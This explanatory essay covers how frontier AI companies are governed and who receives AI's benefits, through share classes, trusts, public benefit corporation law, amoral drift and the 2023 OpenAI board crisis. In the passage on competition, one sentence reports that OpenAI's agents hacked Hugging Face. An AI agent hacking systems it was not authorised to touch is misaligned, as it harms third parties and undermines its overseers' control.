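# Internal governance at frontier AI companies and the pressure to concentrate AI's benefits

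## Who gets the benefits of AI, and how a company decides

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In December 2026, the best-known American ones include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, part of Google's parent company Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook; and SpaceX, the rocket company that took over Elon Musk's AI firm xAI in February 2026. Two of the five include benefiting humanity in their legal purpose. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

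A company's internal governance is the set of rules that determine who picks its leaders, whose interests those leaders must serve, and who can overrule them. Very large sums now depend on these rules. Anthropic and its founders raised more than $107 billion when the company first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June. The people who own what these companies earn need not be the people who decide what the companies do.

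### Four things that a few people can hold

Concentration of benefits means that a small group receives most of the income, ownership, access or power that AI produces. A remedy for one of these four can leave the other three unchanged, yet people tend to argue about them as if they were one thing.

If an insurer replaces 500 claims handlers with an AI model, the money that paid their wages goes partly to the insurer and partly to the model's supplier. Customers may get faster service, and the economy as a whole may gain, but the handlers' households lose income. This is a distributional harm, which is a harm in how gains and losses are divided among people, even when the total gain is large.

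Owning part of a company is a claim on its future value, and it can make a person rich well before they receive any profit. Financial Express reported, from Anthropic's amended prospectus, that each of the company's seven founders had between 241 and 246 million shares, some of them as options. At $97.17, the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, each founder's holding was worth roughly $23 billion.

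Access concerns who may use the models, in how strong a version and on what terms. Microsoft, an early investor in OpenAI, has rights to OpenAI's technology that ordinary customers don't have. Those rights used to exclude AGI, but they have included it since OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that had criticised the original plan, explained the change in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

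Power over decisions is the ability to choose what a lab builds, releases or refuses. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without restriction, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Even if he was right to refuse, the decision rested with a company's chief executive.

The same people often hold all four, since owners usually vote and profit, but the four can be separated. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, while an entity they control, the Founder LLC, holds 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. That vote does not depend on how much of the company they own, so they could give away most of their wealth, spreading ownership or its proceeds, and keep their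 voting power. They would also have some influence over how the donated money is used, because a donor normally chooses the cause.

In the opposite case, many people have access to the AI but only a few share the profits. Suppose a lab sells an excellent AI tutor to two billion families for a dollar a month. The lab takes in $24 billion a year, and if ten people own it, the profit belongs to them.

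Large investors can also hold valuable stakes without votes. Amazon and Google together own 28.4% of Anthropic after its listing, in shares that carry no ordinary voting rights, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. They can still influence Anthropic because both supply it with cloud computing, and a company listens to a supplier it cannot easily replace.

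### Votes and money

A shareholder usually gets what lawyers and economists call control rights and cash-flow rights. Control rights are the power to choose directors, approve or block decisions, and change a company's rules. Cash-flow rights are the claim to a share of its profits or value. In the simplest kind of company, every share carries one vote and an equal claim to the profits, so a person who owns 10% of the shares has 10% of the votes and is entitled to 10% of the profits.

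Calder, a hypothetical AI company, is worth $10 billion. Its founder holds 10% of the value and, under the company's charter, 51% of the votes. Outside investors hold the other 90% of the value and 49% of the votes. If Calder pays out $500 million in profit, the founder receives $50 million and the investors receive $450 million. If a simple majority is enough to elect the board, the founder can choose its members even when the investors disagree.

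The gap between the two percentages changes the founder's incentives. Say she wants to hold back a new model for six months because she thinks it unsafe, and the delay will cost Calder $400 million. She bears $40 million of that loss, and the investors bear $360 million. She will delay the model if doing so is worth more than $40 million to her. In general, a controller with a fraction *a* of the cash-flow rights will accept a cost *C* to the company whenever the private value *B* she places on the decision is greater than *a* × *C*. The smaller *a* is, the less the company's losses deter her.

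The same calculation applies if the safety delay is replaced by a vanity project, such as a $400 million headquarters that nobody needs. Separating voting control from financial stakes lets whoever has the votes ignore financial returns. Whether the public should welcome this depends on what that person wants and who can stop them if they want the wrong thing.

At the far end, *a* is zero or close to it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of its board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the Trust's lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the financial claim attached to the Trust's shares as "very small". A trustee loses nothing personally if a cautious decision costs Anthropic a billion dollars. She also gains nothing by being vigilant, so the arrangement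 depends on her sense of duty and on the people who choose trustees.

Companies usually produce the gap between ownership and voting power with a second class of shares. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the common version, in which Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. Someone who holds all the Class B shares has a majority of the votes once those shares make up more than one-eleventh of the total, or about 9.1%. The same arithmetic roughly matches the often-quoted claim that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, owns about 13% of the company and controls 60% of the votes (for instance, in *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public*, 2026). If his shares all carry ten votes and the rest carry one, then out of every 100 shares, his 13 have 130 votes and the other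 87 have 87, which gives him just under 60%.

### Directors, duties and legal forms

Shareholders of a large company elect a board of directors instead of running the company themselves. The board appoints the chief executive, supervises management and can dismiss it. So the power to choose directors is strong but slow and indirect. Anthropic's Trust, for example, cannot fire Dario Amodei but can replace the directors who can, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out.

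Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for a stated person or purpose rather than for themselves. In an ordinary corporation, they owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. Courts give directors considerable discretion in how they fulfill it.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duty to its stated purpose. It may earn a lot of money, but it must spend that money on its purpose. In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities to make sure they do this.

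A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of those the company affects, and a stated public purpose. A scholar of nonprofit accountability stressed in Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* that the board decides how much weight each of these gets. When Anthropic, itself a PBC, introduced its Trust, it acknowledged that the form lets directors consider the public but does not make them accountable to anyone outside the company, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them.

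In a trust, one or more trustees hold property for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose, and owe a fiduciary duty to that person or purpose. Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust". Its property is a special share in Anthropic, and its purpose is the same as the company's.

Of these forms, only the nonprofit legally determines who gets the money. A PBC can pass its profits to its shareholders, whatever purpose its charter states, as long as its directors have weighed the other interests first. Its "public benefit" status doesn't give the public a claim on those profits.

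### The five companies in December 2026

OpenAI and SpaceX have published their own accounts of who owns them and who holds voting power. The Anthropic figures below come from press reports on its prospectus, and the Meta figures are the ones just checked. The Alphabet entries describe its long-standing share structure in general terms, without current percentages.

| Company | Legal form | Who elects the board | Largest economic stakes | Binding rule that directs value to the public |
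|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation appoints every director | At October 2025: Microsoft about 27%, the Foundation 26%; staff and other investors share 47% | In part: the Foundation's stake belongs to a charity |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the Founder LLC has 50.1% of the vote for the remaining seats | Amazon 14.7%, Google 13.7%; the seven founders together slightly less than Google | No |
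| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation | Alphabet's shareholders; its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long had a majority of votes through ten-vote shares | Public shareholders, many of them through investment funds | No |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes | Zuckerberg about 13%; other shareholders own the rest | No |
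| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Texas for-profit corporation | Holders of ten-vote shares elect a majority; Elon Musk has enough votes to choose the whole board | Musk, about 42% in April 2026 | No |

Some of these numbers are inexact. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), written for European buyers, gives Musk's share of the vote after the June listing as 83.6%, while SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, filed in the United States, gives it as about 82.4%. He has a large majority of the vote by either figure. The 42% figure for his equity comes from The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) and predates the listing.

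OpenAI's percentages matter more, and they are over a year old. Windows Central's *Microsoft skipped OpenAI's 110B raise and says 'we're still good'* reported that in February 2026 OpenAI announced new investment of up to $110 billion, at a valuation of $730 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares for the full amount and the Foundation received none of them, the Foundation's 26% stake would have been diluted to 22% or 23%.

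Even so, the last column shows that OpenAI is the only one of the five companies in which a body with a public purpose, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large part of the company. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Its interests were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That year it made about $41 million in grants, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held.

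That comparison is a little unfair, since the Foundation had received its new stake only in late October. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and what the company calls AI resilience. But OpenAI gave no timetable for spending it, as Not For Private Gain noted. Until the Foundation sells shares or receives dividends, its wealth is little more than a claim on OpenAI's future. The public has no vote on which causes the Foundation funds.

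The founders' pledge in the Anthropic row covers only the founders' own shares. Other shareholders, including Amazon, Google and the people who bought stock in November, can keep all their profits.

A company's legal form, then, leaves most of what matters open. Whether the company has a nonprofit parent, a trust or a founder with ten-vote shares, readers need to know if the arrangement covers distribution or only safety, who can use it, and who can undo it. OpenAI's directors must put the mission ahead of profit when they decide on safety and security, but Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly extend to other decisions where the two might conflict, such as lobbying. A strict safeguard can therefore have no bearing on who gains. A safeguard also needs somebody willing to use it. When OpenAI completed its restructuring, all but one of the Foundation's directors also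 sat on the board of the company that the Foundation controls, so removing that board would largely have meant removing themselves. Another group may also be able to undo the safeguard. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the Trust.

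## Where the pressure comes from

A company can abandon its mission without changing its charter. Managers put off one costly safeguard after another because the people they depend on prefer the profitable choice each time. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this amoral drift in a 2017 paper on publicly traded companies. The law professor Roberto Tallarita first applied the idea to AI companies in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). The main statement of the argument is *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*.

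Hart and Zingales began with a takeover in which a bidder offers shareholders a good price and plans to raise profits by dropping the company's social commitments. Suppose one shareholder would gain $100 by selling, but would give up $1,000 to prevent the harm from dropping those commitments. If her shares have a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, she may feel responsible for only a millionth of the harm, which is worth a tenth of a cent to her. She sells, and so do the others. A board that wants to keep its job anticipates this and drops the commitments before a bidder can.

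The usual remedies for profit pressure take power away from shareholders, for example by giving a founder extra votes. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly put people without a financial stake above their investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that both companies guarded against the wrong people. Researchers and computing suppliers, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders", also hold shares and gain when profits rise. Unlike ordinary shareholders, they can cripple the company by leaving.

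The argument has five premises: a lab needs outside capital, its investors want returns, its staff have much of their wealth in its shares, its partners and founders can leave, and rivals take the business that a cautious lab gives up. The pressure can arise even if everyone involved is sincere about the mission.

### How a sincere guardian gives in

A mission guardian is someone who was not chosen by investors and can overrule them for the sake of the company's mission. Weiss (2026) uses a small numerical example in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* to show why even a perfect guardian might give in.

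A startup is about to release its first product, whose net value to society is *V*. A safety feature would add 10 to that value but reduce profits a little. The guardian wants only what is best for society. The company's one investor cares only about profit, and threatens to cut off funding and close the company unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature. Closing the company has a value of 0.

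| *V* without the feature | What the guardian does if free to choose | What she does under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | Releases nothing (0) | Releases nothing (0) | 0 |
| −5 | Adds the feature and releases (5) | Lets the company close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | Adds the feature and releases (15) | Releases without the feature (5) | 10 |

When *V* is 5, the guardian releases a less safe product, which is the right choice given her options. The threat would fail only against a guardian who refused every compromise, and such a guardian would sometimes destroy useful products.

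By the same reasoning, a sincere guardian may be easier to push on price than on safety. Suppose the investor objects to a low price for public hospitals, not to a safety feature. A dangerous product can do so much harm that the guardian would rather let the company close. But an expensive product that works still helps whoever can pay for it, so she will usually give in rather than let the company close.

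But the example works only if the threat is credible. This investor would lose everything by carrying it out, and the company has no other source of money. Real labs differ a good deal on both points.

### Capital and what it wants

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose supporters had promised $1 billion in donations. It began selling equity in 2019 because it needed far more, and Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion. Your AI Reference (2026), an anonymous news digest and so a weak source, reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, bringing its valuation to $852 billion. Those figures are consistent with February's valuation of $730 billion plus the new money.

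Anthropic raised $65 billion in the spring of 2026, and its November listing raised $81.3 billion, according to The Paypers (2026). It also planned to place about $26 billion of shares privately with companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. WGCU reported that the founders sold more than 23 million of their own shares in the offering at $83 each, so about $1.9 billion of the $81.3 billion went to them rather than to the company.

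Venture capital investors usually gain influence over startups that need money by funding them in stages. As Weiss explains, a company that is running out of cash has to please its current investors, because if they refuse to invest again, other investors become suspicious. An investor could use this influence to demand an earlier release.

By the end of June 2026, an investor could no longer have put much pressure on Anthropic by threatening to withhold the next payment, even before the listing. According to its prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the commentator Zvi, the company had raised $141.1 billion by then and still held about $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments. Its operations also brought in $3.9 billion more than they used in the first half of the year.

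Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of these contracts. Spread evenly, that comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, while its revenue in the 12 months to September was $35 billion. Revenue is growing fast ($16.8 billion of that came in the last three months), so the contracts may be affordable. But if Anthropic held back its products for half a year, it would still owe at least $22 billion for computing. It has enough cash to survive such a pause, but not many of them. The pressure to raise capital has therefore partly become pressure to keep selling to customers.

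OpenAI was seeking new investment in the autumn of 2026 at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, and according to The Paypers it hurried to secure commitments before Anthropic's listing. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams can draw on the income of large advertising businesses, so the pressure on them comes from inside the parent company, where they compete with other uses for the money.

The second premise, that investors want returns, is true of most investors but too simple for the largest ones. Weiss points out that technology companies often invest in AI startups to get early access to a technology or sell more cloud computing. Google and Amazon earn money whenever Anthropic buys computing from them, whatever its shares are worth. They have good reason to want Anthropic to grow, but no obvious reason to want it to charge less or share more.

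Ordinary shareholders want returns, but Anthropic's voting rules give them little power to demand them, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complained. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because the company is a public benefit corporation. Any such discount was hard to see on the first day of trading, when the shares closed 17% above the offer price. Buyers may have been content to put the mission first, but it seems at least as likely that they didn't expect it to cost them much. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly.

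Shareholders without votes can still sell their shares. If enough of them do, the share price falls, and the company's own staff are among those most directly affected.

### Staff who own shares

A startup short of cash pays people partly in shares or options, which become valuable only if the company does well. This gives employees a reason to prefer risky bets, since they get part of the gains if a bet pays off. Employees paid only a salary gain little from such a bet and benefit from a stable employer.

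Anthropic employees held shares and options worth around $232 billion at the offer price, or an average of about $44 million for each of 5,300 workers, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Individual holdings varied widely. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that options on $1 million of stock awarded in 2024 had on average become about $66 million of stock, while people who joined in 2026 had much less time to gain.

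Nobody outside the company knows exactly how the staff's wealth is divided. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that about 5,100 employees had more than $1 million each and nearly 600 had more than $100 million. The research firm Sacra counted only about 2,800 current and former employees with at least $1 million, but its count was of vested equity, meaning shares and options they had already earned the right to keep. The prospectus gives firmer totals. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reported that option holders had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested.

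A decision that lowered the share price by 10% would therefore cost employees about $23 billion between them. They would not necessarily resist it. Dario Amodei told investors that Anthropic turns down talented people who aren't "oriented toward the public benefit", and many employees have pledged shares to charity.

Charitable pledges can also give employees a reason to protect the share price. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that Anthropic adds three shares for every one that longer-serving employees pledge, up to half of their vested holding. An engineer with $40 million in vested shares who pledges half would keep $20 million, and with the company's match her charities would receive $80 million in shares. If the price then fell by 10%, she would lose $2 million and the charities would lose $8 million. She might accept those losses to prevent a serious harm, but she is unlikely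 to be indifferent to them.

Wealth can also make employees independent once they can sell their shares. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and they can sell up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. An engineer with a few million dollars in the bank can afford to resign on principle. This suggests that the pressure from staff shares is strongest when employees are rich on paper and waiting for a chance to sell, as OpenAI's were in November 2023.

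The effect is probably weaker inside a large parent company. Researchers at Google DeepMind may own Alphabet shares, but their price depends on Alphabet's huge advertising business as well as on what DeepMind releases.

### Partners, founders and rivals

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts that Altman told an interviewer OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Anthropic has spread its contracts more widely, agreeing to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft. None of the three could stop Anthropic's work as easily as Microsoft could have stopped OpenAI's in 2023, and each would lose a very large customer by trying.

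Founders can threaten to leave too. Investors often back a startup because of the people who run it, and Weiss notes that a founder's early departure can leave them with what looks like an empty shell. But people can use this power for different ends. A group of OpenAI researchers left and founded Anthropic because they worried that OpenAI was not developing AI safely. Such departures may also speed up drift at the original company, since the people most troubled by its direction are the most likely to leave, and those who remain will find the next compromise easier.

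Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that rival companies without guardians will rush to take any profitable business that a company with guardians gives up for its mission. Kreps raises the same worry about Chinese models that answer almost any question. Anthropic seems to share it. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down the most advanced development, but Zvi concluded from the prospectus that most of this plan depends on other companies joining in. On the day of the listing, Amodei went further and promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. A slowdown that lost Anthropic customers while its competitors carried on would show whether to believe that promise or Zvi's reading.

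Still, the market doesn't always reward recklessness. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI software, Altman postponed OpenAI's own listing and California sued the company. Competition can also widen access to AI even while it discourages caution. OpenAI has cut prices for its cheaper models and told investors that it might cut them further. It's unclear whether the public benefits overall when some rivals accept no restraint at all.

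So the premises hold to different degrees. Capital is a weaker source of pressure on Anthropic than the theory supposes, staff shares are potentially a stronger one, and the power of partners varies by company. By themselves, the premises support only the claim that a company will be penalized for resisting drift, and that the people who can penalize it are often not the ones its governance structure was built to restrain. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* goes further and concludes that drift may be inevitable.

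### Five days at OpenAI

The main test of the argument began on Friday, November 17, 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman as chief executive.

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman, and their four votes were enough.

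On paper, OpenAI's board was about as strong as a board can be. It controlled the company that did OpenAI's commercial work and answered to no shareholders, and Microsoft had no seat on it. It could lawfully make a decision that served the mission even if investors lost a great deal of money.

OpenAI said in its announcement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over as interim chief executive, and two days later the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch.

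By then several groups were pushing back. Microsoft helped lead the negotiations for Altman's return. When these stalled, it announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI team, and it assured OpenAI's other employees that it would have jobs for them too. Some of OpenAI's investors considered writing their holdings down to zero. More than 700 employees (Gadinis 2026), out of about 770, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, also signed.

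The employees also had money at stake, since their shares might have become worthless if OpenAI had collapsed in November. Outside investors had been preparing to buy some of those shares, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes buyers pulling out after the firing. The sale went through in February 2024, with Altman back in charge, and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. That is a rise of about 176%, although the chapter puts it at nearly 300%.

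Altman returned as chief executive five days after the firing. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### Pressure and the board's own mistakes

The crisis is strong evidence that formal control can fail. OpenAI's directors gave way because its employees were ready to leave together, even though no court had overruled the directors and no shareholder had voted against them.

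Microsoft's offer was essential to this. Seven hundred people who want to quit normally have to find hundreds of separate jobs, and each of them worries that the others will stay behind. Microsoft was willing to hire them all and already had the computers they needed.

The offer also changed what the board could achieve by holding out. In Weiss's example, holding out is worth zero to the guardian, because the company closes and nobody releases the product. OpenAI's directors had to expect that Altman and most of the staff would continue the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could stop them. If the directors thought OpenAI's technology was dangerous, holding out could have been worth less than zero to them.

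The employees' reasons for signing are less certain. The pending sale gave them a financial motive, and since Microsoft had promised them jobs, their shares were among the main things they stood to lose. But many also admired Altman, wanted to keep their company together, or were angry that the board wouldn't explain itself. It is also hard to refuse to sign a letter that nearly all of one's colleagues have signed. Comparing signing rates among employees with many shares and those with few would help separate money from loyalty, which the total number of signatures can't do.

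The board's own conduct makes the test even harder to interpret. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The reviewers found that the directors had the authority to fire Altman, but that they had acted in a hurry, without warning important partners, investigating fully or giving him a chance to answer their concerns. A special committee of the new board oversaw the review, and OpenAI released only the summary. Even without the rest of the review, it is clear that the directors gave employees almost no reason to support them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that they were too far from daily work to foresee the reaction, though it acknowledges that this is speculation.

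It is also unclear how much the dispute concerned safety. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) mentions safety concerns as the rationale people gave for the upheaval. Toner told *The Wall Street Journal* that the directors wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. The WilmerHale summary, however, attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, and testimony at a 2026 trial reopened the matter. Fried and Reiter see the episode as a case of guardians doing too much, because the directors risked wiping out the investors and ended up weakening their own cause.

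The episode shows that a board charged with protecting a company's mission can't rely on its legal right to fire the chief executive if it hasn't prepared for employees and the main supplier to take the executive's side. It doesn't show that drift from the mission is inevitable, because a board with published evidence, a successor the staff respected and an understanding with Microsoft might have won.

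### From firing a chief executive to sharing the gains

The November 2023 crisis is only indirect evidence about how AI's benefits are distributed, because nobody was fighting over who should receive them. The directors had not proposed to lower prices, give away shares or limit what investors could earn.

The employees and investors who reversed the board's decision in 2023 would also pay for a large transfer of OpenAI's value to the public. If a future board wanted to give a third of the company to a public fund, employees and investors could again threaten to leave or stop investing. They would have a more direct financial reason to do so than in 2023, because their loss would be the purpose of the decision rather than a side effect.

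Whether they would use that leverage probably depends on how much they would lose. In 2023 they risked losing everything. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and it still completed the largest stock market listing in history. Its investors knew about the pledge when they bought, which makes it easier to accept than a transfer announced afterwards. Small gifts pledged in advance seem compatible with raising a lot of money. Neither company has tried a large gift that its shareholders didn't expect.

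### Profit as a means to the mission

The leaders of these companies deny that making money conflicts with serving the mission. OpenAI has argued since 2019 that donations could never pay for the computing it needs. Amodei said on the day of the listing that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing".

This argument has some merit. A lab that runs out of money can't study the risks of advanced models by building them, and it has little say over how others build theirs. Weiss similarly argues that if unusual company structures drive away capital and talent, the public may lose useful technology as well as gain some protection. Money can also make it easier to refuse a customer. A company that depended on one government contract might have accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic rejected them, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk",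 a designation it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries.

The argument can justify nearly anything profitable, because any sale can be said to help pay for the mission. It becomes testable only when a company says in advance what it will do with the extra money or what it will give up. Anthropic has said little about this. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the company calls safety work "resource-intensive" in its prospectus and says it must divide limited funds between computing power, talent and safety, but doesn't say how much safety gets. Anthropic did disclose that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety during one sample week in July. Without a series of such figures, outsiders can't tell whether safety work grows along with revenue.

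Ownership stakes allow a rough estimate of how the benefits will be distributed. Anthropic's founders own about 10% of the company and have pledged 80% of that, and the public benefit fund should receive at least another 5%. If everyone keeps these promises and the pledges don't overlap, about 13 cents of each extra dollar of Anthropic's value will go to charitable purposes, plus whatever the staff give. At OpenAI the figure is about 22 cents, based on the Foundation's estimated stake after the early 2026 fundraising. Commercial success increases the amount that goes to charity but not the percentage, except that the OpenAI Foundation's warrant could bring it extra shares.

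## What directors owe the mission under law

Investors, staff and suppliers can all make a board regret putting the public first. The directors' legal duties determine whether they must put the public first anyway, and those duties differ between an ordinary company, a nonprofit and a public benefit corporation (PBC).

### One discount under three duties

Suppose an AI company has a model that helps nurses read X-rays, and its board is considering selling it at cost to hospitals in poor countries. The company would give up $200 million a year.

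Directors of an ordinary company have traditionally had a duty to maximize the value of its stock, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013). They could still approve the discount by arguing that it would earn goodwill or win future customers. Their legal position would be weaker if they said the discount would never make money and was for the patients' benefit. The directors of Alphabet and Meta have this kind of duty.

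The lost $200 million matters to a nonprofit's directors only because it could have served the nonprofit's purpose another way. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), one of the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure, applies this principle to the OpenAI Foundation, whose directors owe duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public as its beneficiaries. The directors might still reject the discount if they thought a vaccine program would do more good with the same money.

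A PBC's directors could approve the discount for the patients' sake and say so openly, or reject it for the shareholders' sake.

Most of OpenAI's directors have two of these duties, because they sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company. They must serve the mission when acting for the Foundation, but may weigh it against investors' returns when acting for the company. The agreement with California requires them to take yearly training on the difference. Not For Private Gain expressed doubt that even conscientious directors could consistently keep the two roles apart.

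### How the Delaware statute works

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* governs the boards of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Section 362 requires each company to balance the interests of its shareholders, the interests of the people it affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

The statute defines a public benefit loosely, as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on at least one category of people, communities or interests other than the shareholders as such. A lab that sold its models only to chemists could name scientific progress as its benefit and would not have to share anything more widely. OpenAI and Anthropic went further by naming humanity in their purposes. Their directors must still balance that purpose against two other things, except where OpenAI has a special rule.

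Section 362 doesn't set any weights. Suppose a PBC's board has three ways to price a new model and scores each from 0 to 100 for its effect on shareholders, on the people affected and on the mission. The last three columns show each option's total if the board weights the three interests equally, 20/40/40 or 90/5/5.

| Pricing plan | Shareholders | People affected | Mission | Equal thirds | 20/40/40 | 90/5/5 |
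|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One high price everywhere | 90 | 10 | 10 | 37 | 26 | 82 |
| Discounts in poor countries | 70 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 46 | 67 |
| Free basic version for all | 20 | 60 | 60 | 47 | 52 | 24 |

The board with equal weights chooses the discounts, the 20/40/40 board gives the basic version away, and the 90/5/5 board charges everyone the high price. All three boards looked at the same facts, and a court would probably uphold all three decisions.

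This is because, under section 365, directors satisfy their duty if their decision is informed, they have no conflict of interest, and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The 90/5/5 board could fail this test if it never looked at what the high price would do to users, or if a director owned a rival product that the discounts would have hurt. Otherwise, even if most people would have chosen differently, a challenger has to show that no sensible person could defend the decision, and many sensible people defend high prices.

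A board that refused to consider anyone except shareholders would be taking a bigger risk, because it wouldn't be balancing interests at all. But it could avoid most of that risk by discussing the other interests and recording the discussion, even if it then gave those interests very little weight.

The same leniency lets a PBC's board share the company's gains, though the law doesn't require it to. Fried and Reiter note that the fiduciary duties of the mission guardians at OpenAI and Anthropic don't prevent them from putting other goals ahead of profit. Jones (2026), in *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, doubts that people will use this freedom generously, because he expects them to choose profit over altruism. That seems too sweeping, but it is a reasonable worry about directors whom investors can replace.

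### Who can take a PBC to court

The people a PBC is supposed to benefit can't enforce the balancing requirement. Under section 365, a PBC's directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. If an AI model replaces a claims handler, she has no case under the PBC statute, even if the board gave no thought to people like her.

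Even shareholders can sue under section 367 only if they hold enough stock, alone or together. In an unlisted company, the threshold is 2% of the outstanding shares. At OpenAI's reported March valuation of $852 billion, that would be about $17 billion of stock. Microsoft could sue alone, but an employee with $10 million of shares would have to join with many other shareholders.

The threshold falls sharply when a company lists its shares on a national exchange. The plaintiffs then need either 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion when it listed, so 2% would be $30 billion and the $2 million threshold applies. That was about 20,600 shares at the first day's closing price. Many Anthropic employees could probably meet the threshold individually.

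Listing on the stock market lets far more people challenge a board for neglecting the public, though people usually see it as a source of profit pressure. Shareholders' financial interests are also part of the balance, so listing lets more investors sue under the same section if they think the board has given away too much. These investors are likely to outnumber those who think the board has neglected the public.

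Neither kind of plaintiff has much to gain. If shareholders sue on the company's behalf, any money they recover normally goes to the company. Section 365 also makes it hard to get money from the directors themselves. For the purposes of Delaware's rules on shielding directors from damages and covering their legal costs, directors without a conflict of interest who fail to balance properly have not acted disloyally or in bad faith, unless the certificate provides otherwise. Owning shares doesn't by itself give a director a conflict in a balancing decision if it wouldn't at an ordinary company.

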